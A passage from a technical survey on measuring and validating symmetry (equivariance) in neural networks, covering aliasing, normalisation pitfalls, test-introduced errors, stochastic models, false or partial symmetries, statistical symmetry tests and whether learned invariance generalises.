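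The split by layer pointed to aliasing as the main reason convolutional networks lose their symmetry. Aliasing happens when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal, so fine patterns turn into false broad ones. Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains a wave with 7 cycles, and a layer keeps every second pixel. The 8 remaining values are identical to those of a wave with a single cycle. If the original wave shifts to the right by 1% of the row's width, the broad wave after the layer moves 7% to the left, whereas an equivariant layer would have moved it 1% to the right.

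The two positions differ by 8% of the width, or eight times the shift. This factor of eight is the true number of cycles (7) minus the apparent number (−1, because the wave moves backwards). Gruver and colleagues prove that the squared Lie derivative grows with the square of this factor. If the shift is an eighth of the width, exactly one pixel of the shorter row, the discrepancy is one full cycle and the error vanishes.

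Layers that act on each pixel separately also cause aliasing. For example, setting negative values to zero gives a smooth wave sharp corners, which the pixel grid cannot represent. A test can detect this error with fractional shifts but not with whole-pixel shifts, which only move the values around.

Gruver and colleagues also found that the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on out-of-distribution medical images of tissue and retinas. Equivariance fell by about the same amount in convolutional networks and transformers.

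Later work supports the aliasing explanation. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) redesigned a small image transformer to suppress aliasing. The share of images that kept their predicted label after a random half-pixel shift rose from 82.0% to 98.7%, with no loss of accuracy.

The comparison between architectures has held up less well, because the result depends on the layer measured and the kind of shift applied. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) found convolutional networks more equivariant than transformers in their intermediate layers, and smaller networks more equivariant than larger ones. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, a plain vision transformer was affected most when the shift moved part of the picture out of view, but it beat several transformers with convolutional features when the shifts were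 fractions of a pixel.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they trained small transformers to recognize three-dimensional shapes from sets of points. The models learned an invariance to rotation, shifting and scaling that extended to larger transformations than any in training. The shapes were of familiar kinds and only the transformations were new, so this does not contradict the gap that Gruver and colleagues found.

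Schlesinger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the Lie derivative as used in practice. In one of their experiments, a version of the measure that divides by the size of the output ranked an exactly rotation-equivariant network last, with an error of 0.9999, and an untrained network first, with 0.25. The measure treated any change in the output as error, although the outputs should turn with the input. An arrow that turns with the input changes at a rate equal to its own length, which gives a relative error of 1. The untrained network scored well because its output hardly responded to the input. The wrong ranking comes from the assumed ρ(*g*), not from the derivative itself, but the right ρ(*g*) is often unknown for a network's inner layers.

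### Average or worst case

A tester can report the average error over the group or the largest error. Michaeli and Soudry's baseline, a small transformer, classified 70.4% of test images correctly, and 83.7% of its predictions stayed the same after a random whole-pixel shift. Accuracy fell to 50.9% when they counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

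The average error is useful when inputs arrive in random orientations. The worst-case error matters more if someone might choose an input to cause a failure, or if one bad prediction can ruin a long simulation. But the largest error in a random sample tends to grow with sample size, so worst-case errors are comparable only if the testers tried the same transformations or searched equally hard for bad ones.

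The measured departure from symmetry depends as much on which transformations are tested as on how the results are summarized. Michaeli and Soudry also tested a version of the transformer designed for whole-pixel shifts. Its predicted label stayed the same for 100% of images under those shifts, but for only 87.5% under half-pixel shifts.

### Normalisation and tolerance

An error of 0.1 is meaningless without a scale, but dividing it by the size of the output can mislead. Adding a constant to every energy changes nothing physical, since only differences in energy matter, yet adding 1,000 to the energies in the example cuts the largest relative error from 5% to 0.01%. Bruintjes and colleagues found the same weakness in cosine similarity, a popular score for comparing a network's internal activity, which rises when all the values share a large average. They replaced it with correlation, which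 subtracts the average first. For energies, a similar remedy is to divide the error by how much the output varies between molecules.

Near a stable arrangement of atoms, the true forces are close to zero, so dividing the error by their size turns a tiny absolute error into an enormous relative one. Without the division, though, a model whose outputs are near zero gets a small error whether or not it has learned the symmetry. Domina and colleagues saw the equivariance error of one output rise during training because the untrained network's predictions were close to zero.

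The choice of normalisation can change where symmetry violations appear worst. Proteína is a network that turns random noise into protein structures in gradual steps. Vonessen and colleagues measured the variance of its normalised outputs and found the worst violations halfway through the process. Shen and colleagues measured the share of the loss instead and found them nine tenths of the way through. They argue that the earlier measure reflected both symmetry and the difficulty of the task, which gets easier towards the end.

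To estimate the score a model with no symmetry would get, Schlesinger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that they compare each output with the output for a transformed copy of a different input. A model whose real score is close to the shuffled one shows no detectable symmetry under that measure.

The acceptable error depends on how the model is used. A typical deviation of 0.07 is harmless for someone who needs energies to within 0.5, but serious for someone ranking molecules whose energies differ by 0.05. The tolerance must always be larger than the error the test itself introduces.

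### Errors that the test introduces

Rotating a digital picture by 90 degrees moves every pixel to the position of another pixel. At most other angles, the new positions fall between pixels and the software must interpolate, which blurs the picture slightly. *REViT* (2026) notes that interpolation produces symmetry violations even in a network that is equivariant in theory. In a test by Schlesinger and colleagues, a network with built-in rotational symmetry had a relative error of zero for a quarter turn and 13% for a turn of about 115 degrees, which they attribute to interpolation. Thinning the output grid increased the error to 22%, and blurring before thinning reduced it to 15%.

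Schlesinger and colleagues measured how much rotation distorts images, without using a model. They compared raw images with their rotated copies, using a score that is unaffected by exact rearrangements of pixels. The discrepancy was zero for quarter turns, small at other angles, and negligible on finer grids. Lists of atomic coordinates avoid this problem because a rotation gives each atom new coordinates.

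Rounding affects every kind of input. Single precision, a common number format in deep learning, keeps about seven significant digits, so energies near 10,000 can only take values about 0.001 apart. A difference of 0.001 between two orientations of a large molecule may therefore be only rounding error. Repeating the test in double precision, which keeps about sixteen digits, can distinguish rounding error from a violation the model has learned, because the rounding error almost disappears while the learned violation stays the same size.

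The shortcut formula for the spread can fail in single precision. If the energies are near 10,000 and differ by about 0.01, the formula subtracts two numbers near 100 million to find a difference of about 0.0001. The result is rounding noise and can be negative. Subtracting the mean from each output before squaring avoids this.

### Models that answer at random

When a model's output varies from run to run, as with a language model or a video generator, the symmetry applies to the probabilities of the outputs, not to any single output. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time to a yes-or-no question and to a transformed version that should have the same answer. It respects the symmetry perfectly, yet if each version is asked once, the two answers will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

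Repeated runs on the untransformed input measure this noise. If the randomness is independent from run to run and equally strong for every copy, the variances add:

variance across transformed copies = variance due to broken symmetry + variance across reruns

Suppose a language model estimates White's winning chances in a chess position. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points when the tester repeats the same prompt. Across equivalent positions, run once each, the standard deviation is 5 points. Subtracting the variances (25 − 16 = 9) leaves a standard deviation of 3 points due to broken symmetry. Reporting 5 points would overstate the departure from symmetry because that figure includes the variation between repeated runs.

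Such estimates need many runs. With ten runs of each kind and normally distributed noise, a ratio of 25 to 16 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time even if the model were perfectly symmetric. Averaging several runs for each position before comparing positions reduces the noise but takes several times as many runs.

Fixing the random seed can create false violations. Many image and video generators start from a grid of random noise and refine it. If the tester rotates the input but not the noise, the two no longer match, and even an equivariant generator may produce an output that isn't a rotated copy of the original. The tester has to rotate the noise as well.

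## How can a tester know that the symmetry is real?

A failed symmetry test counts against a model only if the domain has the symmetry. If the domain lacks it, every measure of equivariance error still returns a number, but only a model with a large error can be accurate.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Suppose a tester turns images of digits upside down and expects a model to give the same answer for each as before. This is reasonable for a 0, but an upside-down 6 is a 9, so the answer should change. An upside-down 4 is not any digit, and a normal set of digit images doesn't contain one.

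*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses these digits to classify how a network's built-in symmetry can relate to the function the network must learn. The table applies this classification to testing.

| Type | Transformed input | Example | What a failed test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | occurs in the data, and its true answer matches | 0 | the model made an error |
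| Incorrect | occurs in the data, but its true answer doesn't match | 6 | nothing, because an accurate model fails |
| Extrinsic | never occurs in the data | 4 | depends on the rules of the domain |

The type depends on the input as well as the transformation, so a single domain can contain all three.

In the extrinsic case, the data can't determine the right answer, so the tester has to know the rules. A rotated molecule has the same energy even if the data set never shows it in that orientation, so a model that changes its prediction is wrong. But convention determines whether an upside-down 4 is still a 4.

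Testers can create extrinsic cases by accident. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera pointed at objects on a table. Rotating the picture is equivalent to rotating the objects if the camera points straight down, but if the camera is tilted, the rotated picture shows a sloping scene that the camera could never have recorded. To test the real symmetry, the tester has to rotate the objects and take a new picture.

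A task can also lack a symmetry that the physics has. In one experiment from the 2023 paper, a robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Pushing works the same way in a mirror, but in the mirrored scene the red cube still has to go left. A mirror test is therefore valid for predictions of what a push will do, but it is valid for the robot's choice of push only if the tester also mirrors the goal.

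### What a false symmetry costs

An invariant classifier gives the same answer for every input in an orbit. If the true labels in the orbit differ, some of its answers must be wrong, and it makes the fewest errors by giving the most probable label. For example, if 60% of an orbit's probability belongs to label A and 40% to label B, the best answer is A, which is wrong 40% of the time. Training cannot reduce the error on this orbit below 40%.

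Wang and colleagues prove the general result in the 2023 paper, which adds up the unavoidable errors:

error ≥ sum over orbits of (probability of the orbit − probability of its most probable label)

If the orbit in the example makes up a tenth of the data, it contributes 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 to the bound. For numerical predictions, the corresponding bound on the mean squared error is the variance of the true values over the orbit. With A = 1 and B = 0, the best constant prediction is 0.6, with a mean squared error of 0.24.

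A tester who believed in this symmetry would rank the invariant model above a perfect one. Two inputs drawn at random from the orbit have different labels 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so a perfect model would appear inconsistent that often. The invariant model would never appear inconsistent, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues checked the bound on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. If every upside-down 6 were identical to a 9, the network could classify at most half of the 6s and 9s correctly, and its overall error would be at least 10%. Its actual error was 7.5%, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. They suggest the error fell below the bound because a 6 and an upside-down 9 differ slightly in some fonts. On handwritten digits, where the two shapes are easier to tell apart, the invariant network classified 94%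 of 6s and 95% of 9s correctly.

A false symmetry can therefore cause a gap in accuracy between a network that has it built in and one that doesn't, but such a gap doesn't prove that the symmetry is false. In a version of the robot task, the left and right sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so mirrored scenes never occurred and nothing in the data contradicted the symmetry. The mirror-symmetric network still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for the ordinary one, because it could tell left from right only by learning the shades.

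### Symmetries that hold only in part

The laws of physics often have symmetries that a particular situation lacks. Gravity, for example, makes one direction different from the others. *Learning Physical Dynamics with Subequivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the symmetry that remains, namely the rotations and reflections that leave the direction of gravity unchanged. Turning a pile of blocks about the vertical axis is therefore a valid test, but tipping it on its side isn't, unless the model takes the direction of gravity as an input and the tester tips gravity along with the blocks.

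Translation symmetry can fail for several reasons. A ball bounces back near a wall but not in the middle of the room. A block slides less far on a rough patch of floor. A simulator that stores its values on a grid may respect shifts by whole cells but not by fractions of a cell. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) uses simulated smoke in a closed box, where the walls, a fixed obstacle and the position of the inflow all break the symmetry.

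Some departures are small everywhere. The equation for the flow of heat is symmetric under rotation, but a real metal plate may be slightly thicker in some places than in others. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) uses this example and defines a function as ε-approximately equivariant if, for every transformation,

‖*f*(*gx*) − ρ(*g*)*f*(*x*)‖ ≤ ε

A tester who knows ε can still use the symmetry. Suppose ε is 0.3 degrees, so that rotating the heat source changes the true temperatures by at most that much, after allowing for the rotation. A model whose predictions change by 0.3 degrees may be perfectly accurate. If they change by 1 degree, the errors in the two predictions must add up to at least 0.7 degrees, so at least one of them is off by 0.35 degrees or more. A perfectly symmetric model is also wrong wherever the true change is 0.3 degrees,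 because it predicts no change and so must be off by at least 0.15 degrees in one of the two cases.

Other departures from symmetry are large but local. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) locates them by training two networks to predict the next state, one with the symmetry built in and one without. Both can learn the true rule where the symmetry holds, but where it fails, the symmetric network can only learn an average over the orbit, so the two disagree. In a grid world with obstacles that the state did not record, an agent that relied on the symmetry only where the networks agreed kept performing well as the researchers added obstacles, while a fully symmetric agent quickly got worse.

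The same comparison could show a tester where a symmetry test is valid. It isn't foolproof, because two networks may also disagree where they have little training data. It also can't make the test valid if the symmetry fails everywhere, as it does for tipping under gravity.

Chang and colleagues show that a local break in symmetry can cause errors in estimates of long-term value far from the break. A single wall affects the next step only for an agent beside it, but it can lengthen the shortest path to the goal from distant squares. A tester can therefore check one-step predictions for symmetry away from the wall, but can't assume that the values of those squares are symmetric.

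### Testing for symmetry in data

When the rules are unknown, a tester can look for evidence in data. *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) presents a test of whether a regression function, the average output for each input, has a proposed symmetry. The data rarely contain an input and its exact transformed copy, so the test uses near matches and assumes a limit on how quickly the function can change.

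1. Pick a data point at random and transform it.
2. Find the real data point closest to the transformed one.
3. Compare their outputs, after applying the required change. If the symmetry holds, they can differ only by as much as the limit allows at that distance, plus noise.
4. Repeat many times and count the differences that are too large. If there are more than noise would produce, reject the symmetry.

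Suppose the function can change by at most 1 unit per unit of distance, and there is no noise. If the transformed point is 0.2 from its nearest neighbour, their outputs can differ by at most 0.2 under the symmetry. A difference of 0.7 means that either the symmetry or the assumed limit is wrong.

The test can easily miss a false symmetry when the noise or the assumed limit is large. In one simulation with 1,000 data points and little noise, it rejected a false symmetry in all 100 runs, but when the noise was 20 times as large, it did so in only 9. With 300 data points and little noise, doubling the assumed limit cut the number of rejections from 100 to 3.

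A high p-value means only that the data would not be surprising if the symmetry held, so Christie and Aston warn that it does not establish the symmetry and that the user still needs knowledge of the domain. With finite data, the test cannot be reversed so that a rejection would confirm the symmetry, because every symmetric function has asymmetric functions arbitrarily close to it. Christie and Aston suggest testing instead whether the departure from symmetry is smaller than a chosen threshold.

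Their experiment on handwritten digits illustrates the warning. The test correctly rejected mirror symmetry for all seven digits that look wrong in a mirror, such as 3. But it accepted rotation as a symmetry for every digit, including 6. The data set for each digit contained only that digit and its mirror images, so the test on 6s had no 9s and could not detect that a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9.

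A tester can check whether the test would have detected a violation. In *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024) tested simulated particle collisions that produce two jets of particles. Theory implies that if the momentum of the leading particle in one jet is rotated, the distribution of the leading particle's momentum in the other jet should rotate with it. With samples of 100 collisions, their tests rejected this symmetry at most 0.5% of the time. When they shuffled the data so that the two momenta came from different collisions, the tests rejected it 82% to 92% of the time. The pass on the original data is therefore informative, although the tests might still miss a violation much subtler than shuffling.

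The shuffling check also exposes weak tests. For the Lorentz symmetry of special relativity, which mixes energy and momentum, the new randomization tests rejected the shuffled data 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% for a simpler baseline. Both almost always accepted the original data, but the baseline's acceptance is much weaker evidence of symmetry because it also accepted most of the shuffled data.

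Testers must also take care when they use the same data to find a symmetry and to test it. Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026) study mirror symmetry when the position of the mirror is unknown in *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions*. Estimating the mirror from the data changes the distribution of the test score when the symmetry is real, so the usual thresholds no longer apply. They calculate new thresholds by resampling the data.

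### A symmetric rule and symmetric data

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, use a classifier to measure the symmetry of the data, not of the rule. They randomly rotate half of a data set and train a small network to tell which examples they rotated. If every orientation is equally common in the original data, no classifier can do better than 50% on new examples. If the originals have a preferred orientation, accuracy rises above 50%.

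The classifier's maximum accuracy depends on the group. Suppose every original image is upright and the rotations are multiples of a quarter turn. A quarter of the "rotated" images are turned by zero degrees and look like originals. Even the best classifier gets these wrong, and they are an eighth of all the images, so its accuracy is 87.5%. On handwritten digits, Lawrence and colleagues measured 86.9%.

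On QM9, a standard collection of about 133,000 small organic molecules, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, probably because the software that generated the structures can align molecules in a standard way. On the smaller QM7b collection, it was right about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 65.9% on small neighbourhoods cut out of the QM9 molecules, which had much less of a preferred orientation.

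The rotational symmetry of molecular energy follows from physics, and these findings are not evidence against it. They show that a randomly rotated QM9 molecule is usually out of distribution, so a rotation test on a model trained on QM9 is an extrinsic case with a known right answer. The test can catch a model that has copied the preferred orientation of its training data.

Symmetric inputs don't guarantee a symmetric rule either. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of arrows pointing in random directions, and the task is to say whether each arrow points up. The classifier test would give 50%, because rotated and original pictures look alike. But turning an upward arrow upside down changes the answer from yes to no.

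Small differences between an upside-down 6 and a 9 can determine whether the rule for labeling digits lacks the symmetry or only the data do. Wang and colleagues say the rule lacks it, while Lawrence and colleagues treat the digits as distinct shapes that merely look similar, so that only the data lack it. Both can be right, for different data. The rule is not invariant if an upside-down 6 is identical to some 9 in the data, but if small differences always remain, the upside-down 6 never occurs and only the data lack the symmetry, which is the extrinsic case.

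### One robot command written in two ways

Some transformations change only how the data describe the world. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, studied one in robotics. A command can give each joint's target position or the change from its current position. Anyone who knows the current position can convert between the two by adding or subtracting it.

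Karim and Chlon trained small networks to predict what a robot's camera would see four seconds later. Each network received a numerical summary of the current image and a series of commands written as absolute positions, and predicted the summary of the future image. The researchers then gave the networks the same commands written as relative changes, and ranked 384 candidate futures by how closely they matched the prediction. A perfect prediction would rank the true future first, and random guessing would rank it about 192nd on average.

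| Task | Average rank, absolute commands | Average rank, relative commands | Similarity of the two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, cabinet | 6.2 | 61.5 | 0.37 |
| Two-armed robot, coffee | 4.0 | 53.3 | 0.37 |
| Pushing an object on a flat surface | 66.2 | 169.8 | 0.07 |

The last column shows the cosine similarity, which is 1 for predictions that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On the cabinet task, the networks picked the right series of commands from 32 candidates 53% of the time with absolute commands and 15% with relative ones.

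As the training set grew from 150 to 1,200 examples, the networks improved only on the notation they were trained on. The ratio between the two ranks rose from 2.5 to 9.9, but the similarity of the predictions barely changed.

Before running this experiment, Karim and Chlon had to decide whether the two notations were really redundant. If they were not, forcing a model to treat them alike would erase a real distinction. Their method has two parts.

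- **Equal predictive value.** Each version must predict the outcome equally well by itself. If one is worse, a model that has to give the same answer for both loses at least the difference.
- **Mutual reconstruction.** If each version can be recovered from the other, switching between them loses no information. Karim and Chlon treat this as sufficient but not necessary, because a version may leave out something irrelevant, such as the number of full turns in an angle.

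The method rejected three of the four proposed symmetries. Two cameras filming the same scene failed because one gave an average rank of 6.6 and the other 23.3. Shortened summaries of the commands failed because they lost information. Random changes to the colours of the image failed because they do not form a group.

The two notations passed the check only when it included the robot's current position. Given that position, a linear model could convert one notation into the other almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. From the commands alone, R² was 0.757, which would have led the researchers to reject a valid redundancy.

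However, mutual reconstruction is not enough if one version of a case can be mistaken for a different case. Turning digits upside down passes both parts of the method. The turn is reversible, and a classifier trained only on upside-down digits would do as well as one trained on upright digits. Yet a model that must ignore the turn can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. A tester therefore also has to check whether a transformed input can match another input that has a different answer. Wang and colleagues call a symmetry incorrect when this happens.

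The robot commands carry this risk. A list of zeros means "stay where you are" as a relative command, but as an absolute command it sends every joint to its zero position. The networks' inputs did not specify which notation was in use, so a bad prediction may be a reasonable one for the same command read in the other notation. The failure shows that the networks depended on the notation, but it is weak evidence about how well they had learned the robot's physics.

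Retraining suggests that networks can usually distinguish the two notations on the cabinet task. Networks trained on both reached average ranks of 5.5 and 6.0, which would be hard if they often confused one notation with the other. On the pushing task, training on both with a penalty for disagreement improved the rank for relative commands from 169.8 to 85.7, but worsened it for absolute commands from 66.2 to 79.2. Karim and Chlon attribute the worse result to the weakness of the original model, but commands that the network can't distinguish could also cause it.

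## Do networks learn the symmetries of the domain or of the training data?

Networks without a built-in symmetry tend to learn the symmetries of their training data. They sometimes learn more of the domain's symmetry than the data contain, especially when the architecture has part of it built in, but the learned symmetry can fail on new kinds of input.

### Classes seen in only some orientations

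*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) studies whether a network trained on some objects in every orientation and others only upright would recognize the second group upside down. A child's experience is a similar mixture, since a child can turn a toy in every direction but sees heavy furniture only upright.

Researchers rotated images of handwritten digits to evenly spaced angles and trained a multilayer perceptron (a network not specialized for images), a convolutional network and a vision transformer on them. The training data included every digit at every angle, except that one digit, such as 5, never appeared upright. With eight angles, the networks classified ordinary held-out images about as well as the training images, but they did much worse on the missing upright digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

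Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually as Perin and Deny added more angles, and was high once the angles were close together. An upright 5 looks almost the same as a 5 tilted by a few degrees, so a network that has seen the tilted one can classify the upright one by resemblance alone. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the networks had learned about rotation.

Perin and Deny explain these results with a theory of very wide networks. As the layers get wider, training a network becomes equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The architecture fixes the measure of similarity, called the kernel, before training starts.

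1. Take one image from each class and rotate each image to *N* angles. Label the first class +1 and the second −1, and arrange the 2*N* images in a ring so that the classes alternate.
2. Let *K* be the table of similarities between all pairs of images. If the similarity of two images depends only on how many places apart they are, *K* has a simple effect on any wave pattern around the ring. It multiplies the pattern by a number λ, which depends only on the wave's frequency.
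3. The correct labels +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on are the wave with the highest possible frequency. Call its multiplier λ_*N*.
4. Leave out one image and predict its label from the others. In kernel regression, the error is the image's entry in *K*⁻¹*y* divided by its diagonal entry in *K*⁻¹, where *y* is the list of labels. The first number has size 1/λ_*N*, and the second is the average of 1/λ over all frequencies.

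The size of the error is therefore

error = (1/λ_*N*) / (average of 1/λ)

If it is below 1, the prediction has the right sign and the network picks the right class.

Suppose there are two digits, each shown upright and upside down, and the upright image of the first digit is missing. The similarities in the table are invented, with each image having a similarity of 1 to itself.

| Similarity of the two poses of one digit | Similarity of different digits | Error | Prediction (truth is +1) |
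|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51, wrong class |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33, right class |

The first row is realistic because, as Perin and Deny point out, an upside-down 4 might look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The second digit appears in both poses in both rows, but this affects the result only through the similarities. No step in the calculation can derive the rule that turning a digit upside down leaves its class unchanged and apply it to the first digit.

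The error shrinks as the two classes become easier to tell apart, because the multiplier λ_*N* grows and reduces the numerator of the ratio. It also shrinks as the rotations in the orbit get closer together, because the average of 1/λ grows and increases the denominator. Success therefore comes from resemblance between nearby images, not from the symmetry.

Real digits do not form a perfectly regular ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities to make them fit. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error well for every architecture they tried except a convolutional network ending in global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image. They then extended it to ten classes with 13 images each, where it roughly reproduced the accuracy of a normally trained perceptron as the number of angles grew. Neither curve had the sudden jump we would expect if a network had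 discovered the rule.

The theory also covers built-in symmetry. Global average pooling makes a convolutional network's output identical for all shifted copies of an image if pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Some of the λ are then zero, as is the error, so the network classifies the missing shifts perfectly. A convolutional network whose last layer treats each position separately lacks this guarantee, and it did not generalize well to missing shifts in Perin and Deny's tests.

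The theory's main weakness is that it holds the kernel fixed. Networks of practical size can change during training which inputs they treat as similar, and Perin and Deny do not rule out that some learn symmetries this way. Their experiments on ordinary networks used only handwritten digits. They also note that methods trained on pairs of transformed images have had some success with kinds of object absent from the training data.

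An ordinary held-out set has the same gaps as the training data, so it would not have revealed the failure on upright 5s. Neither would a rotation test on digits that were fully covered in training. To catch this kind of failure, a test has to include transformed copies of the classes that varied least in training.

### Fluid emulators that learned half of a symmetry group

The symmetries of a fluid follow from its equations, whereas whether an upside-down digit keeps its class is partly a matter of convention. In *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators*, Amarel, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next snapshot of a simulated two-dimensional flow from the current one. They used a vision transformer and a UNet, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. Neither architecture guaranteed the symmetries, and the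 researchers did not augment the data.

One set of simulations followed the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids. On a square grid, these equations keep the same form under four rotations (including the one by zero degrees) and four reflections. The starting states in the training data were symmetric under only four of these eight transformations, and both networks learned exactly those four.

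| Transformations | Symmetry of the starting states? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change, half turn, reflections in the two diagonals | yes | accuracy remained good |
| Quarter turns in either direction, left–right and up–down reflections | no | error rose by nearly 10⁴ |

The errors in the table are squared, so a 10,000-fold rise means the typical velocity error grew about 100-fold. Both architectures failed this way with every random seed, although the networks were very accurate on ordinary test data.

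Data can have half of the symmetries of a square, for example when the streaks in every flow run along the same diagonal. A half turn or a reflection in either diagonal leaves the direction of the streaks unchanged. A quarter turn or a left–right reflection makes them run along the other diagonal, which does not occur in the training data.

A mistake in the test could produce the same split. The tester has to transform the two velocity components along with the grid. If the code took the components in the wrong order, it would still handle the half turn and the diagonal reflections correctly, but it would reverse every velocity under the quarter turns and the other two reflections. Reversing the velocities is not a symmetry of viscous flow, so even a perfect emulator would fail those tests.

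Nothing suggests that this happened. Amarel and colleagues mention the need to transform the components. Their networks for compressible flow, where momentum also has two components, had similar errors under all eight transformations. The most direct check would be to run the test on the simulator that generated the data. The simulator should pass for all eight transformations.

The networks trained on compressible flow, in which density varies and shock waves form, also learned a symmetry that their data lacked. The simulated box wraps around at the edges, so shifting the whole flow should shift the prediction by the same amount. Two of the three families of starting states divided the box into four quadrants, and their distribution was not symmetric under shifts. Both networks still had a median equivariance error of about 1% or less.

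The remaining error depended on the architecture. In the transformer, it rose and fell with a period of 16 pixels for horizontal shifts and 64 pixels for vertical ones. Amarel and colleagues suggest this comes from cutting the grid into patches and arranging them in a single sequence, which treats the two directions differently. The UNet, which repeatedly halves its resolution, had a weaker pattern with a period of about eight pixels. Testing only horizontal shifts of 16, 32 and 48 pixels would probably underestimate the transformer's error.

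Amarel and colleagues conclude that what a network learns depends on more than the symmetry of the starting states. Convolutions probably help with translations, because they apply the same operation at every position, but they give no comparable help with rotations. The flow may also help, since shocks and other local structures can arise anywhere in the box. But the two sets of simulations differ in their equations, starting states and smoothness of flow, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

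### Gradient alignment

An equivariance error describes a network's outputs but not how the network came to produce them. Amarel and colleagues therefore also measured gradient alignment, which is how much a training step on one example would help with its transformed copy.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on an example *x*. This shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's parameters.
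2. Work out how a training step on *x* alone would change the parameters, after adjusting for how strongly they affect the outputs.
3. Estimate how much that change would reduce the loss on the transformed example *gx*.
4. Divide by the sizes of the two gradients, and scale the result so that the effect of an example on itself is 1.

Before the division, the quantity is

∇*C*(*gx*)ᵀ χ⁻¹ ∇*C*(*x*)

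where *C* is the loss and the matrix χ makes the adjustment in the second step. A value near zero means that learning about *x* does nothing for *gx*, and a negative value means that it does harm.

The agent on a grid shows what this adds to an output test. Suppose one model has a separate step length for each of the four directions, and another has a single length for all four. Every length starts at 0.8, and the correct value is 1. Both models are exactly equivariant, so an output test cannot distinguish them. After one training step on an upward move, the model with the shared length improves in every direction, so its alignment with the rotated examples is 1. The model with separate lengths improves only for upward moves, so its alignment is 0 and it is no longer equivariant.

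In the Navier–Stokes networks, alignment was substantial for the transformations they learned and close to zero for those they did not. The two groups started with similar alignment and separated early in training. In the compressible-flow networks, alignment stayed positive for all the rotations and reflections.

Alignment and equivariance error correspond less closely in detail. Across individual measurements on compressible flow, their correlation under rotations and reflections was only −0.17. When Amarel and colleagues shifted the Navier–Stokes flows, the transformer's error formed bands, but its alignment decreased evenly with distance.

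The measurements also do not establish that low alignment causes the failure. The failure could instead lower the alignment, because a network that is badly wrong about a rotated flow needs different corrections there. Unlike an output test, the method requires correct answers and access to the network's parameters, so it is more useful to developers who want to understand a failure than to outsiders who want to detect one.

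### Does learned invariance survive new data?

Developers often use data augmentation to supply a missing symmetry, including in models of atoms. The resulting network may pass a symmetry test on familiar inputs, but studies disagree about whether the invariance carries over to unfamiliar ones.

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) report the most pessimistic evidence in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*. They trained five-layer perceptrons to recognize digits in four orientations, leaving out 9s because they resemble upside-down 6s. They trained all the networks on augmented data. Some also had the symmetry built in, and others were trained with an extra penalty for changes in their raw scores when a digit was rotated.

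| Network | Accuracy | Invariance error of raw scores | Similarity of influential pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The raw scores are the numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities. The last column compares the pixels that most influenced the decision, once the images have been turned back to a common orientation. The network with augmentation alone was almost as accurate as the one with built-in symmetry, but it relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations.

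The invariance error in a network's raw scores can be large even when its answers don't change. For example, scores of 20 and 0 for two classes and scores of 30 and 5 both give the first class a probability of almost 100%, but the invariance error, half the squared distance between the two pairs of scores, is (10² + 5²)/2 = 62.5. When an unfamiliar input makes the network less certain, the same variation in scores can change the probabilities.

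Moskalev and colleagues looked for this effect by gradually blending the digits with pictures of clothing. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even with a slight blend, while the networks with built-in symmetry or the penalty stayed nearly invariant. This fits Gruver and colleagues' earlier finding that image classifiers are less equivariant on out-of-distribution images.

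The penalty also made the networks less sensitive to changes of every kind, not only to rotation, which may explain the loss of accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues prove a limited version of this for a network that multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The penalty shrinks the response to the difference *x* − *gx* and cannot increase the network's maximum sensitivity. In their experiments on real networks, the maximum sensitivity fell considerably.

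Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits and tested them on several other image sets, using rotations in steps of 45 degrees. They measured how much the networks' internal features varied across rotated copies of the same image (its orbit), relative to the typical distance between the features of different images.

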